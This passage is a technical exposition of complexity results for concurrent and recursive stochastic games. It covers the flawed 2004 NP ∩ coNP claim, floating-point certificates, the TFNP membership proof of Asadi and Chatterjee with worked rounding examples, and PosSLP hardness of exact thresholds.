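Etessami and Yannakakis gave PSPACE algorithms for deciding thresholds and approximating values in both finite concurrent games and one-exit recursive ones. The existential theory of the reals can express the equation x_u = Val(A_u(x)) with extra unknowns for the players' probabilities and one inequality for each row and column of the matrix. Meiburg's result on this theory now puts the threshold problems in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy.

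For one-exit recursive games, deciding whether the value is 0 takes polynomial time. Deciding whether it is 1 is at least as hard as deciding whether a finite concurrent game has value at least 1/2. The reduction again replaces each loss with two new copies of the start.

A 2004 paper claimed that approximating the value of a finite concurrent game is in NP ∩ coNP. Its algorithm guesses near-optimal strategies and checks them. Etessami and Yannakakis found a serious flaw in the proof, which replaces the game with a discounted one and treats an error bound as constant. In fact, the bound grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. Analysis of the Purgatory games later showed that the algorithm itself fails, because writing down the strategies can take exponential space.

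Frederiksen and Miltersen (2013), in *Approximating the Value of a Concurrent Reachability Game*, instead guessed the strategies in floating-point form. A floating-point number consists of a few significant digits and an exponent, so the exponent of 2 to the power −2ⁿ takes only about n bits. A few significant digits are enough because of a theorem by Eilon Solan. If both players' strategies are fixed and every transition probability changes by a factor of at most 1 + η, the probability of reaching the target changes by at most 4Nη, where N is the number of positions where play can continue. This holds however small the probabilities are.

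Once Max's strategy is fixed, Min has a best reply that is pure and memoryless. For any one such reply, Frederiksen and Miltersen approximate the probability of reaching the target by eliminating positions one at a time without subtracting, which keeps the relative errors small. But Min has exponentially many such replies, and a guessed strategy for Max must be checked against all of them. The checking algorithm therefore uses an NP subroutine to test whether any reply beats the guessed strategy. This puts approximating the game's value in TFNP[NP], the version of TFNP in which the checker can call such a subroutine.

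### A certificate that needs no subroutine

In November 2026, Asadi and Chatterjee proved in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* that approximation is in TFNP, so an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm can check the guess. Their proof also covers games in which Max wants a high long-run average reward.

They first make the game stop with a tiny probability δ at every step, much as Condon did for turn-based games. For the penny game, the equation becomes x = (1 − δ)/(2 − x), and the value falls from 1 to 1 − √δ. With two terraces, the error is about the fourth root of δ. A good approximation may therefore require a doubly exponentially small δ, so they use 2 to the power −2ᴮ, where B is polynomial in the input length.

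The certificate contains a memoryless strategy for each player, together with lower and upper bounds on what that strategy achieves. Suppose L is the proposed lower bound for Max's strategy σ. Instead of trying Min's replies one by one, the checker tests a separate inequality for each position s and each of Min's moves b there:

L_s ≤ (1 − δ) · (average of L after one step from s, if Max plays σ and Min plays b).

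If all these inequalities hold, L is a lower bound against every reply. With n positions and m moves at each, Min has mⁿ pure memoryless replies, but the checker tests only nm inequalities.

In the penny game, let σ guess tails with probability 0.01, and let L = 0.98 and δ = 2⁻¹⁶. If Min hides tails, the average is 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.9802, and if he hides heads, it is 0.99. Both are still above 0.98 when multiplied by 1 − δ, so σ guarantees at least 0.98.

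This test for lower bounds can fail in a game that doesn't stop, such as the turn-based one with s and u, so δ has to be positive. Reversing the inequalities gives a test for an upper bound U on what Max can achieve against Min's strategy τ. If U − L is at most ε everywhere, the two bounds give the value to within ε.

The checker has to test these inequalities exactly, but exact results can be too long to write as floating-point numbers. For example, 1/2 and 2 to the power −2ⁿ are both short in floating-point form, but their difference has 2ⁿ − 1 significant binary digits. Asadi and Chatterjee instead write each number as a sum of polynomially many powers of two, each with a plus or minus sign and an exponent in binary. Adding, subtracting and multiplying such sums is straightforward. To find the sign of a sum, the checker merges terms with equal exponents until all exponents differ. The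 largest term then exceeds all the others combined, so its sign is the sign of the sum.

### Why short bounds exist

The remaining step is to prove that suitable bounds always have a short description. Rounding each value down separately can fail, because the values of two positions may be so close that they round to the same number, while the inequalities require a tiny difference between them. Rounding the gaps between consecutive values preserves the differences, but it can fail too.

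Suppose that, with the strategies fixed, a position of value 2/3 leads to one of value 1 with probability 3/5 and to one of value 1/6 with probability 2/5. The gaps between successive values, starting from 0, are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Rounding each gap down to three significant binary digits gives 0.15625, 0.5 and 0.3125, and adding these up gives bounds of 0.15625, 0.65625 and 0.96875 on the values. The middle bound must be at most the weighted average of the other two, which is 0.6 × 0.96875 + 0.4 × 0.15625 = 0.64375, but it is larger.

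Asadi and Chatterjee solve this by multiplying the gaps by increasing factors before rounding. With factors of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the rounded gaps are 0.125, 0.4375 and 0.3125, and the bounds are 0.125, 0.5625 and 0.875. The average is now 0.575, which is above the middle bound.

This works in general because the lower bound is now a convex function of the value, since each step up in value raises the bound by a larger share of the gap than the step before. A convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, which is what the inequalities require. With more digits and factors closer to 1, the bounds come as close to the values as desired. Each bound is a sum of at most n + 1 rounded gaps, and even a doubly exponentially small gap has a short description. Reversing the players' roles in the same construction gives the upper bounds.

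The same certificates show that the gap problem is in NP ∩ coNP. This is the problem of deciding whether the value is at least r + ε or at most r − ε, given that one of the two holds. The 2004 paper had claimed a result of this kind.

### Exact thresholds and multiplication by matrix

Exact thresholds are harder. Asadi and Chatterjee proved that deciding whether the value is at least r is at least as hard as PosSLP, even if every transition is deterministic, each player has at most two moves and the game has no cycles. Their reduction builds a matrix that multiplies. Let X and Y be two positions with values (1 + x)/2 and (1 + y)/2. By mixing X, Y, the target, a dead end, and copies of X and Y with the players' roles reversed, they obtain a matrix with rows

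(3/4 + (x − y)/8, 1/4 + (x + y)/8)
(1/4 − (x + y)/8, 3/4 − (x − y)/8).

The denominator in the formula for a two-by-two matrix is always 1 here, so the value is ad − bc, which equals 1/2 + xy/16. For example, if both positions have value 3/4, then x = y = 1/2 and the new position has value 33/64. Repeating the construction gives repeated squaring, which a recursive program does by calling the same procedure twice.

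For the upper bound, Etessami and Yannakakis had already expressed "the value is below r" by a formula with existential quantifiers over real numbers. Negating it gives a formula with universal quantifiers for "the value is at least r". Asadi and Chatterjee found an existential formula for this second statement too. If the value differs from r, it does so by at least η, a doubly exponentially small number. Their formula therefore lowers the threshold by η/2, makes δ too small to affect the comparison, and states that a strategy σ and a lower bound L above the new threshold exist. It stays short because it defines η and δ by repeated squaring. Both answers therefore have certificates, though these may consist of real numbers with no short description.

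### What taking turns makes easier

The table compares the two kinds of game.

| Question | Turn-based | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal strategies in finite games | pure and memoryless for both | memoryless but randomised for Min; Max may have none |
| Is the value of a finite game 1? | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Is it at least r? | polynomial time | at least as hard as PosSLP |
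| What is it, within a given error? | polynomial time | TFNP |
| Is the value of a one-exit recursive game 1? | NP ∩ coNP | at least as hard as PosSLP |

The last entry follows by combining the PosSLP result for finite games with the reduction by Etessami and Yannakakis.

The difference is clearest in games without cycles, where a single pass through the equations, starting from the end of the game, gives every value. Each value is a short fraction if players take turns, but the number of digits can double at every position if they move simultaneously.

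Approximating the values of games with simultaneous moves may still turn out to be easy. The only known lower bound is that it is at least as hard as solving turn-based games, which no longer suggests that it is difficult. Lu and colleagues' polynomial-time method for contractions also approximates the values of concurrent games that stop with probability at least δ at each step. But its running time grows with the number of digits in δ, and Purgatory requires exponentially many digits, whereas polynomially many are enough for turn-based games.
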